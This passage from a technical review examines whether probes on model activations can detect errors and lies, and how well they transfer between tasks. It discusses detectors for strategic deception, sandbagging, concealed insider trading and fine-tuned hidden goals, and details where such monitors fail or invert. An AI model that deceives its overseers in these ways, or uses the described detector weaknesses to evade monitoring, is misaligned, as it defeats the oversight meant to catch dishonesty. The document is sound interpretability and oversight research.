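In tests of every probe on every dataset, a probe trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA also worked on the other two. The biology and mathematics sets fell outside this group. This grouping is evidence against both a single code for error and a separate code for every dataset.

The angles between the probes are harder to interpret. The cosine between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes was above 0.7, while most others were below 0.5. The paper calls these nearly orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. If noise were equal in every direction, a probe at that angle would keep half the separation, so one that scores 0.85 on its own task would still score 0.70 on another equally easy task.

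Probes with higher cosine similarity transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, so the cosine accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer. The reported p-value of 0.000038 is based on treating all 42 ordered pairs of tasks as independent. There are only 21 distinct cosines, from seven probes, so the evidence is weaker than it suggests. The covariance-weighted cosine would have been a better measure.

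Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use a penalty that sets most weights to zero. These were as accurate as the ordinary probes but used largely different dimensions for different tasks. The overlap was above 30% between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but below 15% for most pairs of tasks.

Two properties of sparse probes weaken this as evidence of separate codes. If two dimensions carry the same signal, the penalty doesn't favor either, so two probes for the same code can use different dimensions. Some overlap also arises by chance. If each probe used 500 of Qwen's 3,584 dimensions at random, about 14% of one probe's dimensions would also appear in the other's. The overlap is most informative when compared across pairs, and that comparison supports the same grouping as the transfer scores.

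The researchers tested whether probes trained on six of the sets did poorly on the seventh only because a single direction was too simple. They trained 16 small neural networks on the same six sets, together with a gate that decides which network should handle each activation. This did no better on the seventh task than a linear probe trained on the same six, even when the researchers used results on the seventh to choose the settings.

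The failure makes sense because most tasks occupy separate regions of the activation space. The gate can learn which network suits biology and which suits arithmetic, but it has no basis for choosing a network for a region absent from its training data. When tasks have different codes, a more flexible detector helps only if it is trained on examples of each.

### What a probe adds to the model's own confidence

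Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found a similar pattern across ten datasets. Their probes scored above chance on many datasets they were not trained on. A model's output probabilities also predict its errors to some extent, without a probe. When the researchers subtracted the performance of a method based on these probabilities, most of the transfer in Mistral 7B disappeared. They concluded that the model has many "skill-specific" mechanisms for truthfulness rather than a universal one.

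Their comparison is a useful test of whether a probe is worth having, but it doesn't fully test whether the probe adds new information, because two equally good scores can contain different information. For example, if a probe and the output probabilities each had an AUROC of 0.70 and their errors were independent, adding the two scores would give an AUROC of 0.77. A fairer test is whether the probe improves a prediction that already includes the output probabilities.

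### Training on many more tasks

Six training tasks may be too few. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* used 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. It trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 of those kinds and tested them on eight datasets from the other three, which were question answering without a source text, summarization, and sentence completion. The table gives average accuracy on those eight datasets for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, where guessing would give 50%.

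| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 14 other kinds of task | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets of the kind being tested | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| The same, plus the tested dataset itself | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave 64.8% accuracy, and the probes trained on 14 kinds of task were about five percentage points more accurate. Accuracy rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. We would expect both results if the tasks share part of their code, since only adding more tasks averages out the task-specific parts.

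The difference of means hardly improved when its training data included the tested dataset, but logistic regression gained almost ten points. More than half of that gain came from the two summarization datasets, where GPT-4 wrote the false versions. Logistic regression may have learned to recognize GPT-4's way of writing falsehoods.

The shared part also may not represent truth. In the sentence completion sets, the "correct" answer is the more sensible ending to a story or description, which is different from being true. A probe that detects text that makes no sense in its context could do well on these sets and on many factual questions. Text probability alone doesn't explain the result, since classifying by probability scored 49% on HellaSwag, one of these sets, while the two probes scored 60% and 64%.

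### A low-dimensional signal that does not transfer by itself

*The Confidence Manifold* appears to point to a simpler geometry. Its current version covers 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that the useful correctness signal on TruthfulQA lies in 2 to 8 dimensions (3 to 8 in an earlier version). Within those dimensions, classifying an activation by whether it is closer to the average for right answers or the average for wrong ones works as well as a trained probe. Probes reach AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97.

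These scores come from new questions in the same dataset. Although each dataset uses only a few dimensions, those dimensions could be entirely different from one dataset to the next, because a space of several thousand dimensions has room for hundreds of separate five-dimensional codes.

The study also tested a probe trained on TruthfulQA on three other sets: science questions (SciQ), commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) and factual claims (FEVER). Its average score across them was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Refitting the probe on each set gave much better scores, so the signal was present but the TruthfulQA probe did not detect it.

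On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probe scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while a refitted probe scored 0.99. The paper attributes this to nearly orthogonal directions, with an absolute cosine of 0.08, but that cannot be the full explanation. If the noise were equal in all directions, even a cosine of −0.08 would lower the score only to about 0.43. A score of 0.18 requires a real overlap with the opposite sign, which the ordinary cosine can miss when the noise is uneven.

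Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models, but it stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 in the three GPT-2 models. This is a proper test on held-out datasets, and its results are more encouraging for detectors than those of Azizian and colleagues.

However, the comparison changes both the number of training datasets and their similarity to SciQ. The single-dataset probe was always trained on TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers are popular misconceptions, while the joint probe for SciQ was also trained on CommonsenseQA, which, like SciQ, has ordinary questions with supplied answer choices. The improvement may come from having one similar dataset rather than from having three. A probe trained on CommonsenseQA alone and tested on SciQ would distinguish these explanations.

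The gains on individual datasets are mixed too. The reported averages imply a gain on FEVER of about 14 percentage points for Qwen2-7B and 49 for Mistral-7B, but a loss of about two points for Llama-3.2-3B. The averages also leave out HaluEval, on the grounds that its format differs from TruthfulQA's. A detector in use will meet unfamiliar formats, so the HaluEval score would matter most to its users.

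How well probes transfer may depend on the model as much as on the tasks. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained correctness probes on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two. In a Llama model, the probes' accuracy exceeded that of always giving the more common label by 18.9 percentage points within datasets and 15.2 between them. In Gemma and Qwen models, the average margin between datasets was negative. The paper suggests the difference may arise because Llama's training included a stage on factuality and refusal that the reports on the other two don't describe, but the three models differ in too many ways to confirm this.

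The negative margins may also come from misplaced thresholds rather than wrong directions. Gemma's sharp drops were in its two transfers to the PopQA dataset. AUROCs would show whether the ranking there was still good.

### Whose mistakes, and could they be noticed?

The more encouraging studies and the less encouraging ones differ in more than the number of tasks.

| Study | Wrong answers come from | Held-out material | Correct answer available? |
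|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | The participants' own button presses | The other of two tasks | Always |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model | Each of seven datasets in turn | Sometimes |
| Orgad and colleagues | The model | Other datasets among ten | Sometimes |
| *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* | The datasets or a GPT model | Three of 17 kinds of task | If the model knows it |
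| *The Confidence Manifold* | The datasets | One of four datasets | If the model knows it |

When a dataset supplies the answers, it can include a falsehood that conflicts with information stored in the model, and a probe can detect the conflict. The model's own mistakes more often occur because that information is missing or wrong, and such errors may leave no internal trace. Supplied falsehoods are therefore easier to detect than the model's own mistakes, and their signal may well be more similar across tasks.

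The mathematics sets are the closest match to the human experiments. Everything needed to solve a word problem is in the question, just as everything needed for the Stroop task is on the screen. A model that can do the arithmetic but makes a slip could in principle notice it. SimpleQA is the least similar, because its questions are hard even for much larger models, and a model that doesn't know a fact can't find it by checking its answer.

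*The Confidence Manifold* also shows how much easier ordinary questions are. On SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, asking Qwen2-7B how likely an answer was to be true gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as reading its activations. The two methods differed greatly only on TruthfulQA, where asking gave 0.48 and reading the activations gave 0.93. A check in the paper found that answer length was not responsible. But many of TruthfulQA's correct answers deny a popular belief, so a classifier given only the words of the answers would be a valuable further control.

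### Error, difficulty or familiarity

A probe can predict errors from the difficulty of the questions without detecting whether a particular answer is wrong. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 40% of hard ones, and a test contains equally many of each. A probe that reads only whether a question is hard would predict the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.77.

*No Answer Needed* (2025) shows that models carry this kind of information. Its probes read the activations after the question but before the model writes anything, so they cannot be detecting a mistake the model has already written. A direction found on TriviaQA predicted success on other datasets better than the baselines, except on GSM8K, where no method predicted well.

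In the transfer tests by Azizian and colleagues, too, probes transferred among sets of general-knowledge questions but not to mathematics. One explanation for both results is that the probes detect how familiar a question's subject is. A trivia question is usually hard because its subject is obscure, and the signal of obscurity may be much the same in every trivia set. A word problem about apples contains nothing obscure and is hard because it takes many steps. Probes could therefore transfer among trivia sets and fail on mathematics without detecting whether an answer is right.

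*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) also fits this reading. It used a small neural network to predict, from a model's activations, whether the model's reasoning would end in a correct answer. The network transferred in both directions between GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, though its performance dropped slightly more from OlympiadBench to the easier GSM8K than the other way. The paper presents this as evidence that the network detects general properties of eventual correctness. But difficulty probably has enough in common across math problem sets to produce the same transfer.

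Unfamiliarity is a useful warning sign, but it detects errors poorly on well-known topics, where a model can recall a popular misconception as readily as a fact. It would also flag correct answers to obscure questions.

The human experiments could separate difficulty from error because people get many difficult trials right. Fu and colleagues report that one group of neurons signals errors and another signals the conflict people experience while choosing. Some neurons also respond after a correct but difficult choice, which may signal that the choice was hard.

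The equivalent test for a language model compares right and wrong answers to the same question. A researcher can sample several answers to each question, keep the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the probe scores the right answer higher. A probe that tracks only the question's difficulty would perform at chance. TruthfulQA's answer pairs already provide this control, but the model did not write those answers.

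Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, came closer to testing self-monitoring. They started from the idea in decision neuroscience that detecting an error requires a second, partly independent evaluation. If confidence comes only from the process that chose an answer, the chosen answer always has the highest confidence, and the system can never conclude that it was wrong.

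Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and then judged its own answers. It endorsed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. A probe on the activation at the line break directly after the answer predicted these judgments with an AUROC of 0.986, and with 0.958 among wrong answers alone. The model processes text from left to right, so this activation could not depend on the later request to check the answer.

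These high scores are for predicting the model's verdict, not for detecting errors. Since the model judges most of its wrong answers to be correct, a probe that predicted every yes-or-no verdict perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.65 as an error detector. The underlying signal may be better than the verdicts, because the model's threshold is strongly biased toward "yes". Right and wrong answers were 1.67 noise units apart on this signal, which would give an AUROC of 0.88 if the signal were Gaussian.

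The model was much better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than at rejecting its own. The separation was 2.57 for plausible supplied answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones, equivalent to AUROCs of 0.97 and above 0.999. Tests on supplied falsehoods can therefore make error detection look easier than it is for a model's own answers.

To rule out difficulty as an explanation, Kumaran and colleagues trained another probe to estimate whether the model knew the answer to each question. The two probes' directions had a cosine of 0.007, which they take to confirm that the signals are independent. This is weak evidence, because near-zero cosines are common even between probes that detect the same thing. Stronger evidence is that, after they controlled for the knowledge estimate, the line-break probe still improved predictions of whether the model would change a wrong answer.

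They also tested whether the model uses the signal. On a sample of 1,000 questions, replacing the input for the answer's tokens with averages reduced the separation in the model's verdicts from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activation at the line break in a single layer recovered about 74% of the lost separation. Removing only the line-break activation had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

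The signal partly carried over between TriviaQA and MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The directions that predicted which errors the model could fix did not carry over, with cosines of at most 0.027 between the tasks. This loosely resembles the human recordings, where a general error signal coexists with the details needed for correction. But the evidence again comes from only two tasks, and the shared signal predicts when the model will doubt its answer, which can differ from when the answer is wrong.

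## Transfer between kinds of lies

A model may lie because a prompt tells it to, because a user's request puts it under pressure, or because fine-tuning taught it to keep a secret. The lie can be about the world or about the model itself. Researchers usually train lie detectors on lies told on request, which are the easiest to collect, and hope that the model represents other lies the same way.

### From instructed lies to other deception

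Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built a detector of this kind for Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They cut off the ends of simple factual statements and placed each statement after two different system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest person. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the cut hides whether the statement is true, since the probe reads "The blue whale is the" but not the next word. The training label therefore records which instruction the model received, and no training example has to contain a lie.

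The test cases were quite different, and in some a model concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation (sandbagging), or played a role with a motive to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes the experiment as a test of transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception. AUROC exceeded 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that logistic regression was the best of several probe types at telling deceptive replies from unrelated text.

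The published detection rate was at least 96%, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of all token scores pooled across the ordinary replies, when it should have used each reply's average score. Correcting the threshold, with the direction unchanged, lowered the detection rate on the role-play data from 96% to 73.2%.

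The drop is still puzzling. Single-token scores vary more than averages, so pooling them should normally make a threshold stricter. Pooling could make it looser if the highest-scoring ordinary replies were short and so added few tokens to the pool. Plotting the scores against reply length would show whether those replies were short.

A detector that ranks records very well can still miss many deceptive ones at such low false-alarm rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) used a probe on GLM-4.7-Flash to detect falsification in records of Gemini agents. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive records when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it flagged 1%. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread, that AUROC would imply detection rates of about 79% and 71%. The neutral scores probably have a long upper tail, which a plot of the two distributions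 could confirm.

### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions also raise false alarms that no threshold can fix. Natarajan and colleagues found that the default probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The role called for protecting the company, so the probe may have detected a departure from the role.

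To isolate the effect of the instruction, Jayabahu ran a control with inserted replies that said nothing about the secret bit and so could not be lies about it. Probes still separated honest from deceptive instructions. On the model's own replies, such probes did not rank actual lies consistently. The remedy is to keep the prompt the same and change only the reply, as von Klinski and colleagues did with personas.

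*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares deception prompted by an instruction with spontaneous deception, which occurred without one. AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 for prompted deception but only 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous deception. The gap suggests that the detector had learned to recognize the instruction, although wrong labels may account for part of it. In one case, the reply labeled deceptive disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful reply, and the detector gave the two almost equal scores. Researchers could check the spontaneous labels by hand and train a probe on the confirmed cases. If that probe succeeded, it would show that the original detector had missed an available signal.

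### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to compare kinds of lies. It contains seven datasets with a total of 72,863 lies and honest replies, written by Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B and Gemma 3 27B. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts something the model believes, which the researchers usually establish by asking the model under neutral prompts. Cooney and colleagues object that a model may hold a belief in one context but not in the one where the supposed lie occurs.

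The datasets differ in the reason for lying and in what the lie is about. Five of them are:

| Dataset | Reason for the lie | Subject of the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The system prompt asks for a wrong answer | Facts, such as whether Bishkek is a city |
| Convincing game | The system prompt asks the model to lie or to claim a trait | The model's character, such as selfish or supportive |
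| Harm-pressure choice | The user states a harmful aim | The answer to a hazardous-science question |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The user states a harmful aim | Whether the model knows the answer |
| Gender secret | Fine-tuning | Whether the model knows the user's gender |

Another dataset, soft trigger, uses models fine-tuned to underperform on yes-or-no questions when the prompt contains a phrase from a certain family.

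*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists three probes from the benchmark. The Mean Probe trains on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. The Follow-Up Probe reads the model's activation at the word "No", which the researchers insert after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" The Upper-Bound Probe trains on the benchmark itself. Cooney and colleagues report that earlier detectors had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the settings. On the knowledge reports, only the Upper-Bound Probe detected the lies, and the Mean Probe's AUROC for Llama was 0.12.

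Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give a fuller breakdown for four of the datasets. They added 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, to training data like the benchmark's own. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral at 20% and 66% of its depth.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Follow-Up Probe | Upper-Bound Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
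| Convincing game | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.54, 0.55 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.43, 0.29 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.47, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.42, 0.12 | 0.94, 0.95 |

The high upper bounds show that something in the activations separates the two classes, but it need not be lying. In the convincing game, Mistral's upper bound was 1.00 even though the released benchmark has no Mistral replies for that game. Mistral was apparently processing another model's replies, labeled by that other model's beliefs.

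For gender secrets, transfer is near chance while the upper bound is perfect, as we would expect from a code that isn't shared. The upper bound could also come from the subject of the question. Comparing denials about the user's gender with honest denials about the user's age or hair color, for the same model, would help distinguish these explanations.

On harm-pressure choice, even the Upper-Bound Probe did only moderately well. The reply is a single letter, which may give probes little signal, and many labels may be wrong. In the review by Cooney and colleagues, the automated checker disputed the answer key for a third of the Llama replies labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. Weak signal and bad labels would lower every probe's score, but they can't explain why the logistic regression's score fell from 0.64 to 0.31 in deeper layers. That drop suggests a direction that reverses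 between layers, as happens with negation. Testing more layers on relabeled data would show whether it does.

### Why denials of knowledge are the hardest

In the knowledge reports, a user announces a plan such as a cyberattack and asks only whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question. "I don't know" is a lie if the model gave a consistent answer under neutral prompts, and honest otherwise. A reader therefore can't tell from the transcript alone whether the model lied.

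The lie is also the cautious reply, while an honest "Yes" sounds cooperative toward someone planning an attack. A probe that had learned to detect bad conduct might score the "Yes" higher than the lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* reports separate probe results for replies that deny knowledge, which lets us check how much the wording matters. The fourth column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the AUROC of a detector that flags every denial.

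| Model | Lies that are denials | Honest replies that are denials | AUROC of flagging denials | Probe AUROC, all replies | Probe AUROC, denials only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 90% | 7% | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Mistral | 100% | 65% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Qwen | 95% | 2% | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

Qwen's score falls from 0.87 to 0.62 when every reply is a denial, so much of the apparent transfer came from the wording of the replies.

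Wording could also explain the Mean Probe's 0.12 on Llama. A detector that treated every denial as honest would score 0.08, even if Llama's code for lying were not reversed. Scoring the Mean Probe on denials alone would test this.

Wording alone can't explain the result for Mistral, where most honest replies are denials too. A detector that responded only to wording would have an AUROC of at least 0.32, but the logistic regression of Moustafa and colleagues scored 0.13. If they used the full set of Mistral replies, its AUROC among denials was at most $0.13/0.65 = 0.20$, even if it ranked every honest "Yes" as more suspicious than every lie. The detector must therefore have responded, with the wrong sign, to something that differs between lying and honest denials.

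One possible explanation for the inversion is that the probe associates honesty with confident recall. A model that denies knowing an answer is lying only if it knows the answer, so such a probe would rank the lies as more honest than the truthful denials. To test this, researchers could train a probe on harmless questions to detect whether the model knows the answer, remove that probe's direction from the activations, and see whether the inversion disappears.

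Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model's internal representation of a plain fabrication is inverted when the model falsely denies having hazardous knowledge. The audit results make that less likely, because probes trained on instructed lies ranked Mistral's denials in the right order, with an AUROC of 0.69. The inversion seems to depend on how the probe was trained, so it may come from a confound in one training set rather than a reversed representation in the model.

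Lies about knowledge also require the model to have a belief about itself. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B about four hidden behaviors it had never been trained to have. It reported having them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. If a model's views about itself are this unreliable, some of its supposed lies may not contradict any belief.

### Changing the reason and changing the subject

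For the lie-detection case in the audit study, researchers trained small neural networks as probes on instructed deception for all four benchmark models, then scored them on three other datasets without retraining. With 3,000 training replies and access to activations at six depths, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new instructed lies and 0.67 on the other kinds.

Llama has replies in all four datasets, which together vary both the reason for lying and its subject:

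| | About the world | About the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt can ask for a lie | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| The user states a harmful aim | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Much of the signal survived when only the subject changed, but almost none did when the reason changed. As separations, the four scores are about 3.2 and 1.2 in the top row and 0.0 and 0.2 in the bottom row. This points to a confound with the instruction, as the researchers also suggest. Their probes never received the system prompt directly, but the model had processed it, so the prompt's effects were in the activations.

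In the training dataset, some replies are honest even though the prompt asked for a lie, because the model ignored the instruction. These replies can be used to check what a probe detects, since a probe for lying should score them low and a probe for the instruction should score them high. Reporting their scores separately would take almost no extra work.

Increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 replies improved detection of new instructed lies by at least 0.05 but lowered the average AUROC on other lies by 0.015 to 0.028 for probes that used activations. The score on other lies fell in seven of the eleven combinations of model and dataset, with the largest drop (0.157) for Mistral on harm-pressure choice. The larger samples probably worsened the suspected confound by letting the probes exploit details specific to instructed deception. If random error were the main problem, more data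 would have helped.

A change of scale between datasets seems to matter little. When the researchers standardized the inputs using the new dataset instead of the training data, average AUROCs changed by at most about 0.04. They did not report detection rates at a fixed threshold, so the thresholds may have shifted.

### A separate probe for each kind

Natarajan and colleagues argue that lying is heterogeneous and that developers should choose a probe for the deception they fear most. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B, keeping the same training statements and changing the pair of instructions. For example, one pair contrasted a direct answer with an evasive one, and another contrasted real sources with invented ones. Sixteen of the pairs targeted types of deception from an existing taxonomy.

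| Probe | Mean AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Default honest and dishonest instructions | 0.689 |
| Single probe with the best average on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best taxonomy probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The default probe's scores ranged from 0.984 on the convincing game to 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know. A probe trained on instructions to give the more convenient answer scored 0.697 on MASK. For nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained directly on that dataset scored at least 0.993, so the low scores were not due to a missing signal.

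The 0.374 is a mild inversion, and the Boeing example suggests a cause. When a role calls for lying, a truthful reply departs from the role, and the default probe may score that departure as deceptive. Testing both true and false replies in roles that call for a lie and roles that don't would separate lying from departing from the role.

The best taxonomy scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the probe for each dataset using the same data that produced its score. On one dataset with only 54 replies, the best of 16 independent probes would average about 0.64 even if all of them were at chance. The choice wasn't all luck, though, because when the researchers picked a probe on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance.

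Natarajan and colleagues also generated a new test set for each of the 16 types. The matching probe was among the top three for eight types, and it beat the default probe for twelve. But the model was again told whether to deceive, so deception was still tied to an instruction. Many probes also did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, and the researchers acknowledge that this may reflect a shared signal of deceptive intent.

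They also use intent to explain why the instructions matter. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC among 2,000 probes, while the subject of the training facts accounted for 2.5%. But both classes contained the same facts, so a probe could only learn to tell the instructions apart. The choice of instructions would therefore matter most whether they created an intention to deceive or only left a trace of their wording.

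The scores of the different probes fell into five clusters, one of which contained only control probes for behavior such as joking. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, were highly correlated. The researchers take this as a sign of a few underlying directions. But they computed the correlations over all datasets pooled, so two probes could correlate because both score replies in one dataset higher than replies in another. Computing the correlations within each dataset, separately for lies and honest replies, would remove these differences between datasets.

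### One code or several

Some evidence supports the case for several variables. Matched probes did better than a general one, and the reason for a lie mattered greatly in the audit study. Earlier probes also missed the sycophantic lies that Ying and colleagues collected. In Moustafa and colleagues' experiments, training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together was not the best option for any dataset. More flexible classifiers did not consistently improve results, so a linear boundary was probably not the main limitation.

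Different kinds of lies may still share a common code that the training data failed to isolate. All three DolusChat types come from one collection, so mixing them would not average out what is peculiar to that collection. Natarajan and colleagues varied the instructions but used the same short facts. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied instructions on 31 models, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains for some models and large losses for others.

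*Telling FIBS* makes the best case that earlier training data were too narrow. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks. In most families, they took an earlier conversation and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" These transcripts cover all four combinations of an honest or deceptive first answer and a "Yes" or "No" reply. The reply is false when it doesn't match what happened before, so a probe can't infer the label from the first answer or the word "Yes" alone. Finding a direction for the mismatch between belief and assertion requires this design.

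Nearly all the labels came from facts visible in the transcript. The researchers then tested the probes on lies that cannot be identified from the transcript. These included denials by eight models, seven of the ones Cooney and colleagues had fine-tuned and one new model. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 for the one that underperforms at mathematics.

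The weakest result may not be a failure of transfer, because the mathematics model may not have believed it had the hidden behavior until the context included an example of it. AUROC rose to 0.93 once the example was included. The new model hides a goal only when its system prompt describes the user as a business customer. The probe detected 94% of its false denials to business customers, but only 2% of its denials to free users. If the model takes on a different persona for free users, that persona may believe it has no hidden goal, in which case its denials would not be lies.

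The added question turns every kind of lie into a false answer about the model's earlier behavior, so the probes might succeed by detecting that one kind of answer, even if the original lies share no representation. The model's preference for admitting or denying, measured from its output probabilities, had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the most flexible probe. Testing the same probes on the original replies, without the added question, would show how much the common format contributes to their success.

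Performance on a separate sabotage test kept improving as the training set grew to about 153,000 transcripts. But the smaller samples included equal numbers of transcripts from every family, so the experiment varied the number of examples and not the number of kinds. If the kinds share a code, adding more kinds should help even when the total number of examples stays fixed.

A direct test would be to train probes on one, two, four and eight kinds of lies, keeping the total number of training examples constant, and score each probe on a kind it has never seen. The lies and honest replies in the test should follow the same instruction and use the same words. If the model represented each kind of lie with an unrelated code, the score on the new kind would stay near chance however many kinds the training data included.

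## Training a detector on the part of the code that tasks share

If different kinds of lie share part of their code, a detector should be trained to find that part and ignore the rest. The conditions for transfer suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. Center the activations of each task, so that offsets between tasks can't influence the probe.
2. Train on several tasks, each with both lies and honest replies.
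3. Restrict the probe to directions along which the tasks agree.
4. Choose the layer and every other setting by leaving out whole tasks.
5. Set the threshold for the place where the detector will run.

The final score should come from a task that played no part in any of the steps.

### Centering, and what it needs from a new task

Researchers have labels for the training tasks, so for each task they can subtract the midpoint between the mean for lies and the mean for honest replies. This removes the offset $b$ even if lies are much more common in some tasks than in others. Subtracting the plain average would work less well, because it would put both the honest replies from a task with 1% lies and the lies from a task with 99% lies near zero.

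A new task has no labels, so the detector can use only the average over all its replies. Estimating that average takes a batch of replies, so the detector can't judge the first reply on its own. When lies are rare, the average is also far from the midpoint between the two classes. If the classes are 4 noise units apart and 1% of the replies are lies, a threshold at the average would flag 48% of the honest replies.

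When nearly all replies are honest, flagging a fixed share of the highest scores works better. In the same example, flagging the top 1% would catch about 85% of the lies and flag only 0.15% of the honest replies. But this rule produces the same number of alarms however many lies there are. If there were no lies, every alarm would be false, and if 10% of the replies were lies, the rule could catch at most a tenth of them.

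*Telling FIBS* avoids estimating a task average. After a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", the researchers insert "Yes" into one copy of the transcript and "No" into another, score both, and subtract. As in the earlier model of a lie, let $q$ stand for the model's belief and $a$ for the inserted reply, each $+1$ for "Yes" and $-1$ for "No". If the mean activation is $b+q\,u+a\,v+q\,a\,m$, where $b$ is everything specific to the transcript, the difference between the two scores of a linear probe is

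$$2\,w\cdot v+2\,q\,(w\cdot m).$$

The offset and the direct code for belief, $u$, are gone. The first term is the same for every transcript, and the second depends only on whether "Yes" would be true. This method works on a single reply and doesn't depend on how common lies are, but it requires a follow-up question, two readings of it, and an offset that doesn't change with the inserted word.

### Training on several tasks

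Every task should have a similar influence on the probe. *Telling FIBS* used equal numbers of truthful and false transcripts, controlled for length and number of messages, and capped each of the 28 families at 8,000 transcripts. Without a cap, the largest families would dominate the average, and their task-specific parts would not cancel.

Adding more examples doesn't help if they all contain the same confound. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe trained on 129,776 replies, the largest training set they compared, but it ranked answers almost perfectly backwards on their compliance test. Their own probe passed that test after training on simple facts, some with prompts that demand the wrong answer. Under those prompts, the models assigned the false answer a probability above 99%, so the true answer was unlikely as well as contrary to the prompt. Their probe also scored 1.000 on a test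 in which earlier rounds of a game had made false answers more likely.

### Keeping the directions on which tasks agree

Averaging may not cancel a task-specific part if the training tasks are unevenly mixed. Let $\delta_k$ be the coding direction of task $k$, $\bar\delta$ the average over $K$ tasks, and $\Sigma$ the noise covariance. A simple remedy is to treat disagreement between tasks as extra noise:

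$$S=\frac1K\sum_k(\delta_k-\bar\delta)(\delta_k-\bar\delta)^\top,\qquad w=(\Sigma+\lambda S)^{-1}\bar\delta.$$

With $\lambda=0$, the probe is the noise-corrected difference of means. Increasing $\lambda$ turns the probe away from directions in which the tasks differ, and a very large $\lambda$ has nearly the same effect as erasing those directions.

Suppose three training tasks have the coding direction $2(g+s)$ and a fourth has $2(g-s)$, where $g$ and $s$ are perpendicular, $|g|=1$, $|s|=2$, and the noise level is 1. With $\lambda=0$, the probe's AUROC is 0.999 on the first three tasks and 0.16 on the fourth. With $\lambda=1$, its AUROC is 0.95 on the first three and 0.88 on the fourth.

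But the penalty does nothing if the four task-specific parts are equally long and at right angles to one another. Their sum is then at right angles to every difference between tasks, so $S$ has no effect on it. The four parts all have the same component along that sum, but a fifth task's part may not. Any pooled probe has this weakness, including the one that Ying and colleagues trained on all their datasets, and only testing on a task left out of training can reveal it.

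Too strong a penalty can also reduce accuracy. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tested a related penalty on image classification. As the penalty grew, the network's representations of same-class images from different domains became more similar. Accuracy on the unseen domain peaked at a penalty weight of 0.01 and then collapsed. If only some kinds of task share truth directions, a penalty that strictly enforces agreement across tasks would discard those directions in the same way.

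### Leaving out whole tasks

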